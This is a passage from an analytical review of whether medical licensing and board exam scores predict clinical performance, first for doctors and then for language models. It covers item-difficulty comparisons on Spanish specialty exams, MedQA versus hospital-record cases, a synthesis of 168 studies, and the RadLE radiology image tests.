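Norcini and colleagues examined 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania from 2003 to 2009. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools abroad and taken Step 2 of the USMLE. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), they report that patients of higher-scoring doctors were less likely to die in hospital. After they adjusted for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each additional standard deviation in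 score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower relative risk of death, for example 9.6% instead of 10%.

*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024) later found an effect of similar size. It combined scores from all three Steps and covered 196,881 Pennsylvania hospital stays for five common conditions. Each standard deviation increase in the combined score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death in hospital (95% interval about 1% to 10%).

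Certification scores show the same pattern. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. By 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%. Supervisors' ratings of these doctors at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes.

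The American Board of Internal Medicine now offers an open-book alternative, with questions every three months. ABIM (2025) reports that seven-day mortality also differed between the top and bottom quarters of doctors on these questions, by 8%, or 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. The hospital stays took place in the two years before the doctors began the assessment, so the scores did not strictly predict mortality.

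All four studies are observational. Doctors who score well may also be more careful or better organised, and their patients may do better for those reasons instead. Gray works for the board, which has an interest in showing that its tests matter. We can't infer much about any one doctor from such small differences, though they add up over hundreds of thousands of patients.

A review, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, describes a study of family medicine residents in which licensing scores predicted later examination scores but did not correlate with supervisors' ratings. The mortality studies cover internists and family physicians, and their results do not transfer directly to radiology. Radiologists are rarely in charge of a hospital patient's care, so the accuracy of their reports would be a more natural outcome to study than deaths.

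### Why the same score can mean different things

The doctors in the mortality studies had all been through medical school and supervised training. Among such doctors, those with higher scores tend to have better results, but the studies do not show what a score indicates in the absence of that training. Doctors usually gain practical skill and judgement along with factual knowledge, because they acquire all three while training on the wards, whereas a language model can learn the facts from text alone. The judges who set an Angoff pass mark rely on knowledge, skill and judgement going together when they imagine a borderline candidate.

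Here is a made-up examination with 60 items on facts and 40 on interpreting cases:

| | Facts (60) | Interpretation (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model | 58 | 22 | 80 |

The resident and the model have equal scores but different abilities. If examiners know from experience that residents with a total of 80 can usually interpret a case, they would be right about this resident but would wrongly infer that the model can interpret one too.

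Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if two test takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the ability and $g$ for the group, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. Once the ability is known, the group should add no information. In the example it adds a great deal, because the model answers 97% of fact questions correctly and the resident answers 75%, although their total scores are equal.

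Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should not read a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait unless they have checked for invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in models and people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Examiners can test invariance one item at a time by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applies such checks to a first-year university mathematics examination, comparing students grouped by gender, experience and earlier mathematical knowledge. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies similar checks to language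 models. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, an average of 31.8% of items became significantly easier or harder relative to the others when the language changed from English. If translation can change the relative difficulty of items, switching from human to machine test takers could plausibly change it too.

### The four Spanish examinations

Spain holds parallel examinations for doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists who want to enter specialty training. Each item has four options, and candidates gain three points for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) uses 839 valid items from the January 2026 examinations and, for nearly all of them, the share of candidates who chose each option.

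They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They ran each on the examinations once with a neutral prompt and once with an "expert" prompt, for 12 configurations in total. Newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-5.2 at high effort did best, answering 795 of the 839 items correctly (94.8%), and Haiku did worst, at about 85%.

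For each item, the researchers compared candidates' facility with the models' facility, meaning the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly. They counted only candidates who had attempted the item, because models never leave blanks. The comparison covers the 828 items with complete data:

| Examination | Items | Candidates' mean facility | Models' mean facility | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
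| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The correlation is Spearman's, which would be 1 if the items had the same order of difficulty for models and candidates, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. The overall figure of 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45) is a moderate correlation. The models averaged 72% on the tenth of items that candidates found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth.

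All 12 configurations answered the same 668 items (80.7%) correctly and missed the same 10. The configurations differed only on the other 150.

### What a stronger test taker would look like

A correlation of 0.40 does not by itself show that the items work differently for models. With so many items at 100%, the models' ranking of items has many ties, and 12 configurations give only a rough estimate of an item's difficulty. Both would lower the correlation even if the models differed from people only in being better candidates. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the correlation expected in that case.

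They placed every item on a difficulty scale according to candidates' results. Then they assumed that the models had the same advantage over candidates on every item, so that the chance of a correct answer was

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty for candidates and $\Delta$ is the models' advantage. Take an advantage of 3, chosen here for illustration, and 12 models whose errors are independent:

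| Candidates correct | Chance that one model is correct | Chance that all 12 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 11% |

Every item becomes easier, but the order stays the same, and the whole panel should seldom get the hardest items right.

The researchers chose the advantage that reproduced the models' actual average accuracy and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of runs between 0.59 and 0.66 and none as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted that all 12 configurations would correctly answer about 51 items that fewer than half of candidates got right, but the actual number was 147. Versions of the simulation that allowed for guessing, or for items that discriminate more sharply, led to the same conclusion.

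The result is good evidence against the explanation that models are like candidates with a uniform head start. García-Hidalgo and colleagues note that it does not rule out every account based on a single scale of difficulty. They could not test formally for invariance because they had only totals for each option, not individual candidates' answers.

The choice of models could also explain part of the gap. Six of the 12 configurations are the same GPT-5.2 model with different settings, and the other six are three models from one company. Related models tend to get the same items right and wrong. A simulation that treated them as 12 independent test takers would overestimate the correlation and underestimate the number of items that all 12 answer correctly. Also, 24 nursing and pharmacy items had images that the candidates saw and the models did not. The models scored 71% on these and 95% on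 the other items in those examinations, so some items were harder for them for reasons unrelated to medicine.

The study is also limited to one year's examinations, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They did not test for contamination, and a new examination can still contain questions that resemble older ones. The company that funded the work runs a medical chatbot, but the researchers left the chatbot out of the main analyses and reported its score (80.4%) separately.

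### Other evidence on what models find difficult

The correlation was lower still on American questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, 667 USMLE items, each already answered by more than 300 medical students. The models' order of difficulty correlated with the students' at only 0.13. Of the third of items that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

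These figures are low partly because marking an answer only as right or wrong leaves out how sure the model was. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 open models on items from the USMLE and the American examination for physician assistants. Whether a single model answered an item correctly correlated at between 0.08 and 0.27 with the item's difficulty for people. The probability the model gave to the correct option correlated more strongly, at up to 0.33 and 0.39 on the two examinations.

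How difficult people will find a question is also hard to predict by any method. When Xiong and colleagues combined several models' judgements with features of the text, their best predictions reached correlations of 0.45 and 0.49. The Spanish study used different items, but its correlation of 0.40 looks less low compared with these results than with a perfect 1.

### Wrong answers and surface cues

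When the 12 Spanish configurations answered wrongly, they chose the distractor most popular with candidates about as often as candidates would have. They did so in 63.7% of their 672 wrong answers. Picking at random among three distractors would give 33%, but distractors are not equally tempting, so García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated the rate expected if models erred as candidates do. For example, if 60 of every 100 candidates who get an item wrong choose option A, a model that gets it wrong should choose A 60% of the time. Across all the errors, the expected rate was 64.9%, which is within the margin of error of the actual one.

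When these models answer incorrectly, they seem to choose the same distractors as people, and about as often. The researchers caution that this does not prove that models and people share misconceptions. They devised the comparison after seeing the data, and it treats errors on the same item as independent.

They then looked for clues in the wording. A simple program that used 11 surface features, such as option length and words like "always", answered 34.4% of the items correctly. Always choosing the longest option scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Spanish item writers evidently tend to make the correct option longer, a flaw that NBME warns about.

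The models showed no clear sign of depending on these clues. They scored 93.2% on the items that the program could solve, which were also easier for candidates, and 91.7% on the rest. After adjustment for difficulty for candidates, the models' odds of a correct answer were slightly lower on the solvable items, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test covers only the clues that the researchers thought to measure. Even so, a flaw that gives away the answer to about a third of items cannot explain scores above 90%.

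### Items that every model answers correctly

Like the items that every model misses, those that every model gets right cannot affect a ranking:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Every model answered items 1 to 3 correctly, so these items have a facility of 100% and no discrimination. Removing them would reduce the totals to 2, 1 and 0 but leave the gaps between the models unchanged. The same items might separate human candidates well.

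This affects reliability, which is how consistently a test separates the people or models who take it. A common measure is Kuder-Richardson formula 20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $p_i$ is the facility of item $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of total scores. The value approaches 1 when the same test takers do better on item after item, which spreads the totals out. An item that everyone gets right adds nothing to the sum or to the variance. A long examination made up mostly of such items therefore separates models about as well as a much shorter one.

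On the Spanish medical examination, KR-20 for the 12 configurations was 0.86, but this high figure depends heavily on Haiku. Haiku's two configurations got 178 and 181 of the 203 items right, while the other ten got between 193 and 202. The variance of the totals is about 51 with Haiku and only 6 without it. The published totals and KR-20 imply that KR-20 for the other ten configurations alone is between about 0.2 and 0.33. The examination reliably separates Haiku from the stronger models, but it is a poor guide to which of those is best. García-Hidalgo and colleagues likewise treat KR-20 as a description of their panel, not as the reliability of the examination for people.

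More items are useful when a wider range of models is tested. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 models 100 items on each of 11 medical topics, taken from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. They kept an item only if models that did well on it also tended to do well on the rest of its topic. Of the 1,100 items, 645 passed, but only 31 of the 100 on communication skills did. Some of the rejected items may have been too easy or wrongly keyed, and others may test something different from the rest of their topic. Either way, researchers cannot assume that an item that separates stronger students from weaker ones will do the same for models.

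### Whether the order of difficulty matters

A defender of examination scores could accept all these results and still argue that the models' knowledge is real. People may find an item hard because they have forgotten a rare disease or never met a patient who had it. A model trained on a large share of the world's medical text should have less difficulty with rare diseases. If it correctly names the enzyme missing in an uncommon disorder, its answer is correct even if most candidates have forgotten the enzyme. Doctors also differ among themselves, and a radiologist and a psychiatrist would rank the difficulty of the same items very differently.

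This reply is right about knowledge. The item statistics give no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 could answer about 95% of these questions, and a student who wants an obscure fact explained doesn't need a model that has trouble with it.

The reply is weaker when someone uses the score to predict what else a model can do. A human candidate who answers the hardest items has nearly always mastered the easier ones and much that the examination does not test. Examiners rely on that pattern when they infer general competence from a few hundred items. If models acquire knowledge in a different order from people, a model's success on a hard item is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

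Researchers who only want to compare models can avoid the human scale. Luo and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of their items from models' answers alone. With those estimates and part of a new model's answers, they correctly predicted 83.3% of its results on the remaining items. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they warn that invariance can fail between models trained on different data. A scale built from models isn't tied to the pass mark or to patients' outcomes, so researchers would have to establish separately what a score on it means for clinical work.

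## Comparisons of exam scores with performance on clinical tasks across models

The mortality studies compared doctors' examination scores with their patients' outcomes. Researchers can give several language models both an examination and a set of clinical tasks, then check whether the models that do better on one also do better on the other. Each model is a single observation, so a study of seven models has a sample size of seven, however many questions each model answers.

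*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pronounced gap between models' accuracy on exam-style questions and on decisions taken from hospital data. This gap alone does not show whether exam scores predict which models do better on clinical tasks, because that depends on whether the differences between models carry over. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on the hospital data, the exam would still predict perfectly which model was best.

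### Matching MedQA questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues ran this comparison with MedQA and the records of a large academic medical centre. They classed the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its standard medical code. They then searched the records for ten progress notes in which a physician had listed that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For example, the adrenal nodule question from the first section would be matched with ten patients whose doctors had recorded an adrenal adenoma. They counted a model as right on a hospital case if it reached the decision the physician had recorded.

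Their main measure was

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the hospital case} \mid \text{correct on the matched MedQA question})$$

The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated from them and gives a model's accuracy on hospital cases when it had answered the matched question wrongly:

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α (after a right answer) | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
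| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues note that α would approach 1 if the test had perfect criterion validity, but it was only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on hospital cases. They conclude that a correct answer to a MedQA question does not strongly predict a correct decision about a similar patient.

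That comparison understates the link, because the overall accuracy already includes the cases that followed a right answer. If $a$ is a model's MedQA accuracy and $\beta$ its accuracy on hospital cases after a wrong answer, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = a\,\alpha + (1-a)\,\beta$$

provided that the overall figure covers the same matched cases. Solving for $\beta$ gives the last column. On average, the models were right on 45% of hospital cases after a right answer and 23% after a wrong one. Part of the difference must come from common diagnoses being easier in both settings, but that still counts as prediction. As a model's MedQA accuracy nears 100%, α also has to converge on its overall accuracy, whatever the test is worth.

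So individual answers carried some information about similar patients. The models' total scores carried almost none about which model was best. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 went from second to sixth. Spearman's correlation can be worked out from the differences $d$ between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 57.5}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.03$$

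Allowing for the tie between PMY MedLlama and Biomerge changes the rank correlation to −0.04. Alaa and colleagues describe their results as showing a "modest correlation", which fairly describes the link between individual questions and cases, but the two rankings are essentially unrelated.

### How much weight seven models can bear

The correlation of −0.04 is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Without GPT-4 and Llama 3, the correlation would be 0.46.

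GPT-4's result is particularly hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the hospital cases. If it had declined 40% of them, for example, and those counted as errors, its score of 28% would mean it was right on 47% of the cases it answered, about the same as Llama 3. Failing to answer so often would still be a problem for a hospital, but not one caused by a lack of medical knowledge.

Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is also crude. A question about a child with Kawasaki disease may have aspirin as its answer, and matching by drug code could pair it with adults who take aspirin after a heart attack, even though the two decisions require different knowledge. The physician's note is also an imperfect reference standard, because a model could propose an equally good drug that doesn't match the recorded decision.

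The text and the table disagree in places. According to the text, GPT-4 led on MedQA, but in the table PMY MedLlama did. The text also lists an eighth model, a version of OpenBioLLM, that has no row in the table. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint, so they are worth checking against the version published later that year at the ICML machine-learning conference.

All seven models are now old, and five came from the top of a public leaderboard for medical models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that MedQA scores predict performance on clinical tasks. It is more useful as a demonstration that hospitals can test an examination in this way.

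### What MedQA covers compared with hospital notes

The same researchers also examined content validity. They used a program to find medical concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines several standard medical vocabularies, in each MedQA question and hospital note. They then sorted the questions and notes into 15 clinical scenarios, such as making a diagnosis, managing treatment and considering side effects.

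MedQA covered a range of these scenarios but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The hospital notes also contained far more concepts than the questions did. This is expected, because under the rules for writing examination questions, writers remove details that do not affect the answer. Alaa and colleagues suggest that the extra details may have distracted the models and lowered their accuracy. They did not test this. A test would require giving models the same case with and without the irrelevant details.

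A count of concepts measures how crowded a note is, not how difficult the decision is, because a long note may state the diagnosis several times and a short question may depend on a single unusual finding. The result about treatment is easier to act on, since an organisation that wants help with prescribing could give the treatment questions more weight or write more of them.

### A synthesis of 168 studies

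Kim and Yoon (2025) combined published studies in *Questioning Our Questions* and found a more favourable result. From 19,322 papers, they kept 168 that reported tests of at least three language models on a medical task. These contained 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. For each task, they compared the models' ranking with their rankings on MedQA and other benchmarks. They then averaged the correlations, giving larger evaluations somewhat more weight.

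MedQA had the highest average correlation, 0.59. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.52, which means that the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the task in roughly three out of four pairs of models, compared with the half expected by chance.

Although Kim and Yoon call these tasks real-world clinical performance, many of them were examinations. Two-thirds of the evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and 16% used questions from board examinations. MedQA predicted those best:

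| Source of the task | Tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board examinations | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes from textbooks, societies and websites | 20 | 0.66 |
| Questions that patients often ask | 8 | 0.58 |
| Case vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

Averaging these figures, weighted by the number of tasks, gives the overall 0.59. Without the board examinations and quizzes, the average falls to about 0.50. The remaining tasks still include vignettes based on published case reports or written by language models.

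The correlation also varied by type of task. It was 0.70 for tasks that tested diagnosis or clinical knowledge, 0.48 for overall management of a patient and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. It was 0.80 for treatment, but that figure came from only five tasks. MedQA scores also predicted performance beyond multiple-choice tasks. The correlation was 0.55 where experts had rated the models' answers, only slightly lower than the 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks.

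MedQA's correlation with the clinical tasks probably reflects general ability more than medical knowledge, since the better models in these studies were mostly better at everything. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the same tasks, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52.

Models also rank in much the same order on different medical question sets. Across 112 models, the rank correlation between MedQA and MedMCQA was 0.95. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) likewise reports high correlations among four such benchmarks, but only a moderate correlation between them and the votes of ordinary users on a public website that compares chatbots. Testing a model on a second examination therefore adds little to what the first showed.

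### What pushes the 0.59 up or down

The choice of studies probably raised the figure. Teams that compare three models often pick ones so different in quality, such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small open model, that almost any sensible test would rank them correctly. Kim and Yoon's studies date from January 2023 to January 2025, when such gaps were wide, and more than half of the evaluations tested GPT models.

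Other features of the data make the correlations less reliable. A task could have as few as 20 cases, which gives a model's accuracy a margin of error of about 20 points, enough to scramble the order of similar models. The average task included only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the result of any one task is weak evidence. Kim and Yoon also had to guess which version of a commercial model many studies had used, generally assuming the latest one available a few months before the paper was submitted or published.

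No published score existed for 42% of the combinations of model and medical benchmark, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from each model's other scores. When they tested the method on known scores they had hidden, its estimates were off by only two points on average. But estimating one benchmark from others makes the benchmarks look more alike, and small differences between them, such as MedQA's lead of 0.59 to 0.56 over a set of genetics questions, mean little.

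Other studies show that the result depends on the task. *MedGUIDE* (2025) tested models on decisions based on clinical guidelines and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on the professional medicine questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 0.71 with scores on a test of following instructions. The strong correlation with the medicine questions is unsurprising, because guideline decisions and examination questions both have settled answers.

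Safety may be harder to predict from exam scores. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. MedQA scores correlated significantly with how well models avoided actions of doubtful value (0.51), but not with their overall safety scores or with how often they recommended everything essential.

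### Why an examination can sort models but not rank the best ones

Here are six made-up models that take an examination and then work on clinical cases:

| Model | Examination | Clinical cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 32% |
| C | 75% | 45% |
| D | 90% | 58% |
| E | 92% | 62% |
| F | 94% | 55% |

The rank correlation between examination scores and performance on the cases is 0.83 across all six models, but −0.5 among D, E and F alone. The correlation falls because these top three models have such similar examination scores that other factors determine their order on the cases. The examination is not a worse test in the second calculation. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. It also explains why university admissions tests predict grades poorly among students at a selective university, since applicants with low scores were never admitted.

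A standard formula estimates the effect. If $r$ is the correlation in the full group, and the examination scores in a narrower group are $u$ times as spread out (measured by the standard deviation), the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. Starting from 0.59, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.34, and reducing it to a tenth lowers it to 0.07. The leading models on the Vals AI leaderboard are less than a point apart on MedQA, so their order there would be nearly useless for predicting their order in a clinic.

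*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 319 multiple-choice questions about Chinese-language guidelines, and every model got between 311 and 318 right. Ten equally good models with independent errors would be expected to differ by about that much by chance. The same models also answered open-ended questions about 852 written scenarios and 365 real laboratory reports. Their scores, which measured how many of the physicians' criteria an answer met, ranged from 29% to 66% on the scenarios and from 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports.

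The correlations between the multiple-choice scores and performance on these two tasks were −0.18 and −0.40. Zhao and colleagues rightly call these figures uninformative, because the multiple-choice scores hardly vary.

Scores on the two open-ended tasks also correlated weakly with each other (0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73). OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the scenarios and first on the laboratory reports, though the researchers used it through its website rather than under the same conditions as the other models. If the weak correlation is real, clinical performance involves more than one ability, and no single test could predict all of it. A harder examination would separate the best models' scores again, but researchers would still need to check those scores against performance on each kind of work.

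Restriction of range explains only part of the difference between the hospital-record experiment and the synthesis, because the seven models in the experiment still spanned 26 points on MedQA. GPT-4 had the highest estimated clinical performance in Kim and Yoon's data but the second-lowest accuracy on the hospital cases, probably in part because it often failed to answer. Working from long hospital notes is also more like information extraction, where Kim and Yoon found a correlation of 0.28, than like answering board questions. With only seven models, the experiment could easily have produced a correlation of −0.04 even if the true value were 0.59. The two results are therefore compatible. MedQA scores separated weak models from strong ones across a wide range of quality, but there is no good evidence that they can rank models of similar quality for clinical work.

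### The case for keeping examination benchmarks

Defenders of examinations can accept all of this and still want to keep them. Their most practical argument is that examinations take less work to run and mark. Marking a multiple-choice answer means comparing one letter with a key, while NOHARM needed 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings to cover 100 cases. A small research group can run MedQA in an afternoon without access to patient records or approval from a hospital.

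Examinations are also repeatable. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared 28 configurations of two very different kinds of system on the same 1,273 MedQA questions with the same scoring rule. The paper gives this control over the comparison as its reason for choosing MedQA, and does not present the questions as a full measure of clinical reasoning. Ratings by a panel of doctors are harder to reproduce because another panel may be stricter.

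Another advantage of licensing exams is that thousands of people have taken them, so models can be compared with human candidates, which most clinical benchmarks don't allow. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* describes licensing examinations as a consistent framework for judging whether models have the knowledge expected of doctors. The Spanish item statistics are a reason for caution, since equal total scores can reflect different abilities, but a pass mark still gives a rough idea of how much a doctor has to know.

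The strongest argument for examinations is that clinical tasks require medical knowledge, even if knowledge alone is not enough. A model without knowledge of a drug interaction cannot warn anyone about it. An examination can therefore screen out models that lack basic knowledge before doctors spend time on them. This remains useful for small models that a hospital might run on its own computers. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests of current models, MedQA scores still ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%.

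However, a hospital that screened models by requiring 60% on MedQA, the approximate pass mark for doctors, would have rejected three of the seven models in the hospital-record experiment, including Llama 3, the most accurate on hospital cases. The four accepted models averaged 36.5% on those cases, and the three rejected models averaged 36%. Seven models are too few to show that screening doesn't work, but a low threshold that removes only models clearly lacking medical knowledge is safer than the pass mark for doctors. Every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above 60%, so a 60% threshold would no longer have removed any of them.

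*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) sensibly argues that researchers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deployment. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients.

Developers could also do more to show what their scores predict. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a checklist for medical benchmarks that includes correlation with clinical performance. A benchmark gets no points if its developers ignore the question, one for a theoretical discussion and two for preliminary evidence. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals supply this evidence by testing public benchmarks against their own records and publishing only the results, which would keep patient data in the hospital. A hospital would need to test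 about 29 models, many more than seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The models should preferably be close enough in quality that the hospital might have to choose between them.

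## Trials and case studies closer to clinical practice

Even a high correlation across models would not tell a hospital what happens when one particular model reads a scan, questions a patient or advises a doctor. Researchers can test these tasks directly. Their designs range from some that still resemble an examination to others that take place in a clinic:

| Design | What it adds to an examination item | What it still leaves out |
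|---|---|---|
| Open-ended image cases | The model must find the abnormality and name it | Patient history, earlier scans, normal scans |
| Simulated consultations | The model chooses what to ask and which tests to order | Real patients |
| Randomised studies with users | People decide what to tell the model and which advice to follow | Real illness |
| Trials and deployments in clinics | Effects on staff and patients | Often, long-term effects on health |

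### Naming a diagnosis from the image alone

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists and residents at several institutions for difficult cases. Two board-certified radiologists selected 50 images: 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray. The models received each image without patient history or answer options and had to give the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct diagnosis half a point.

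Four radiologists, four trainees and five models took the test. The researchers ran each model three times in August 2025, through its public website and with its reasoning mode on:

| Readers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 6–19% |
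| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The models' multiple-choice scores would not have predicted their low scores on RadLE. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had each answered about 80% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image questions correctly, but those questions came with answer options and usually a short case description. The RadLE cases were deliberately hard, so some drop was inevitable. Radiologists still scored 83%, so the images contained enough information for an expert. The gap between radiologists and models is therefore more informative than the models' scores alone.

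The trainees' overall score of 45% is doubtful. The same paper reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no weighted average of those scores can be as low as 45%. Weighting them by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation reproduces the reported total for every model, but for the radiologists it gives 87% rather than the reported 83%.

The discrepancy affects a later claim. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published in November 2025, Datta and colleagues report that the model scored 51% through its website and an average of 57% over three runs through Google's API. If the trainees scored 56%, Gemini was roughly level with them, not ahead. Either way, the best model's score had risen by more than 20 points in about three months, and radiologists were still far ahead. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score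 on the DXIT's image questions, so that examination could have been used to identify a strong model, but not to measure how far it fell short of a radiologist.

Acute appendicitis was one of the cases that Gemini solved and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 never reliably identified the appendix. Its reasoning alternated between Crohn disease and a bowel that had folded into itself, and its final diagnosis was the latter. Gemini located the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out several similar conditions.

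### What the images leave out of a radiologist's day

Naming a disease from one selected image is still a small part of a radiologist's job. In a hospital, the radiologist might find the adrenal nodule from the first section while looking through several hundred images for something else. An earlier scan may show that the nodule has not grown in years. The radiologist then decides whether it needs follow-up, explains this in a report that the referring doctor can act on, and calls someone at once if the same scan shows a blood clot in the lung.

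| Task | Text item | RadLE case | Working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the abnormality | The item writer has done it | On one selected image | Among hundreds of images |
| Name it without options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise a normal scan | No | No | Yes |
| Compare with earlier scans | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Write a report and pass on urgent findings | No | No | Yes |

The absence of normal scans matters because it hides false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show something important, and a model detects 45 of them but also reports an abnormality on 95 of the 950 normal ones. About two-thirds of its alarms are then false, and radiologists may start to ignore them. On a test made up only of abnormal cases, this model would score 90%, the same as a model that detects as many abnormalities but never raises a false alarm.

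### Penalising confident mistakes

RadLE 2.0, a newer version of the test, measures whether a model leaves a case to a radiologist when it should. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that it compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer earns more points at higher confidence, a wrong answer loses a matching number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

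The maximum is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Here are two made-up models that give every diagnosis with full confidence:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| Model B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 800 |

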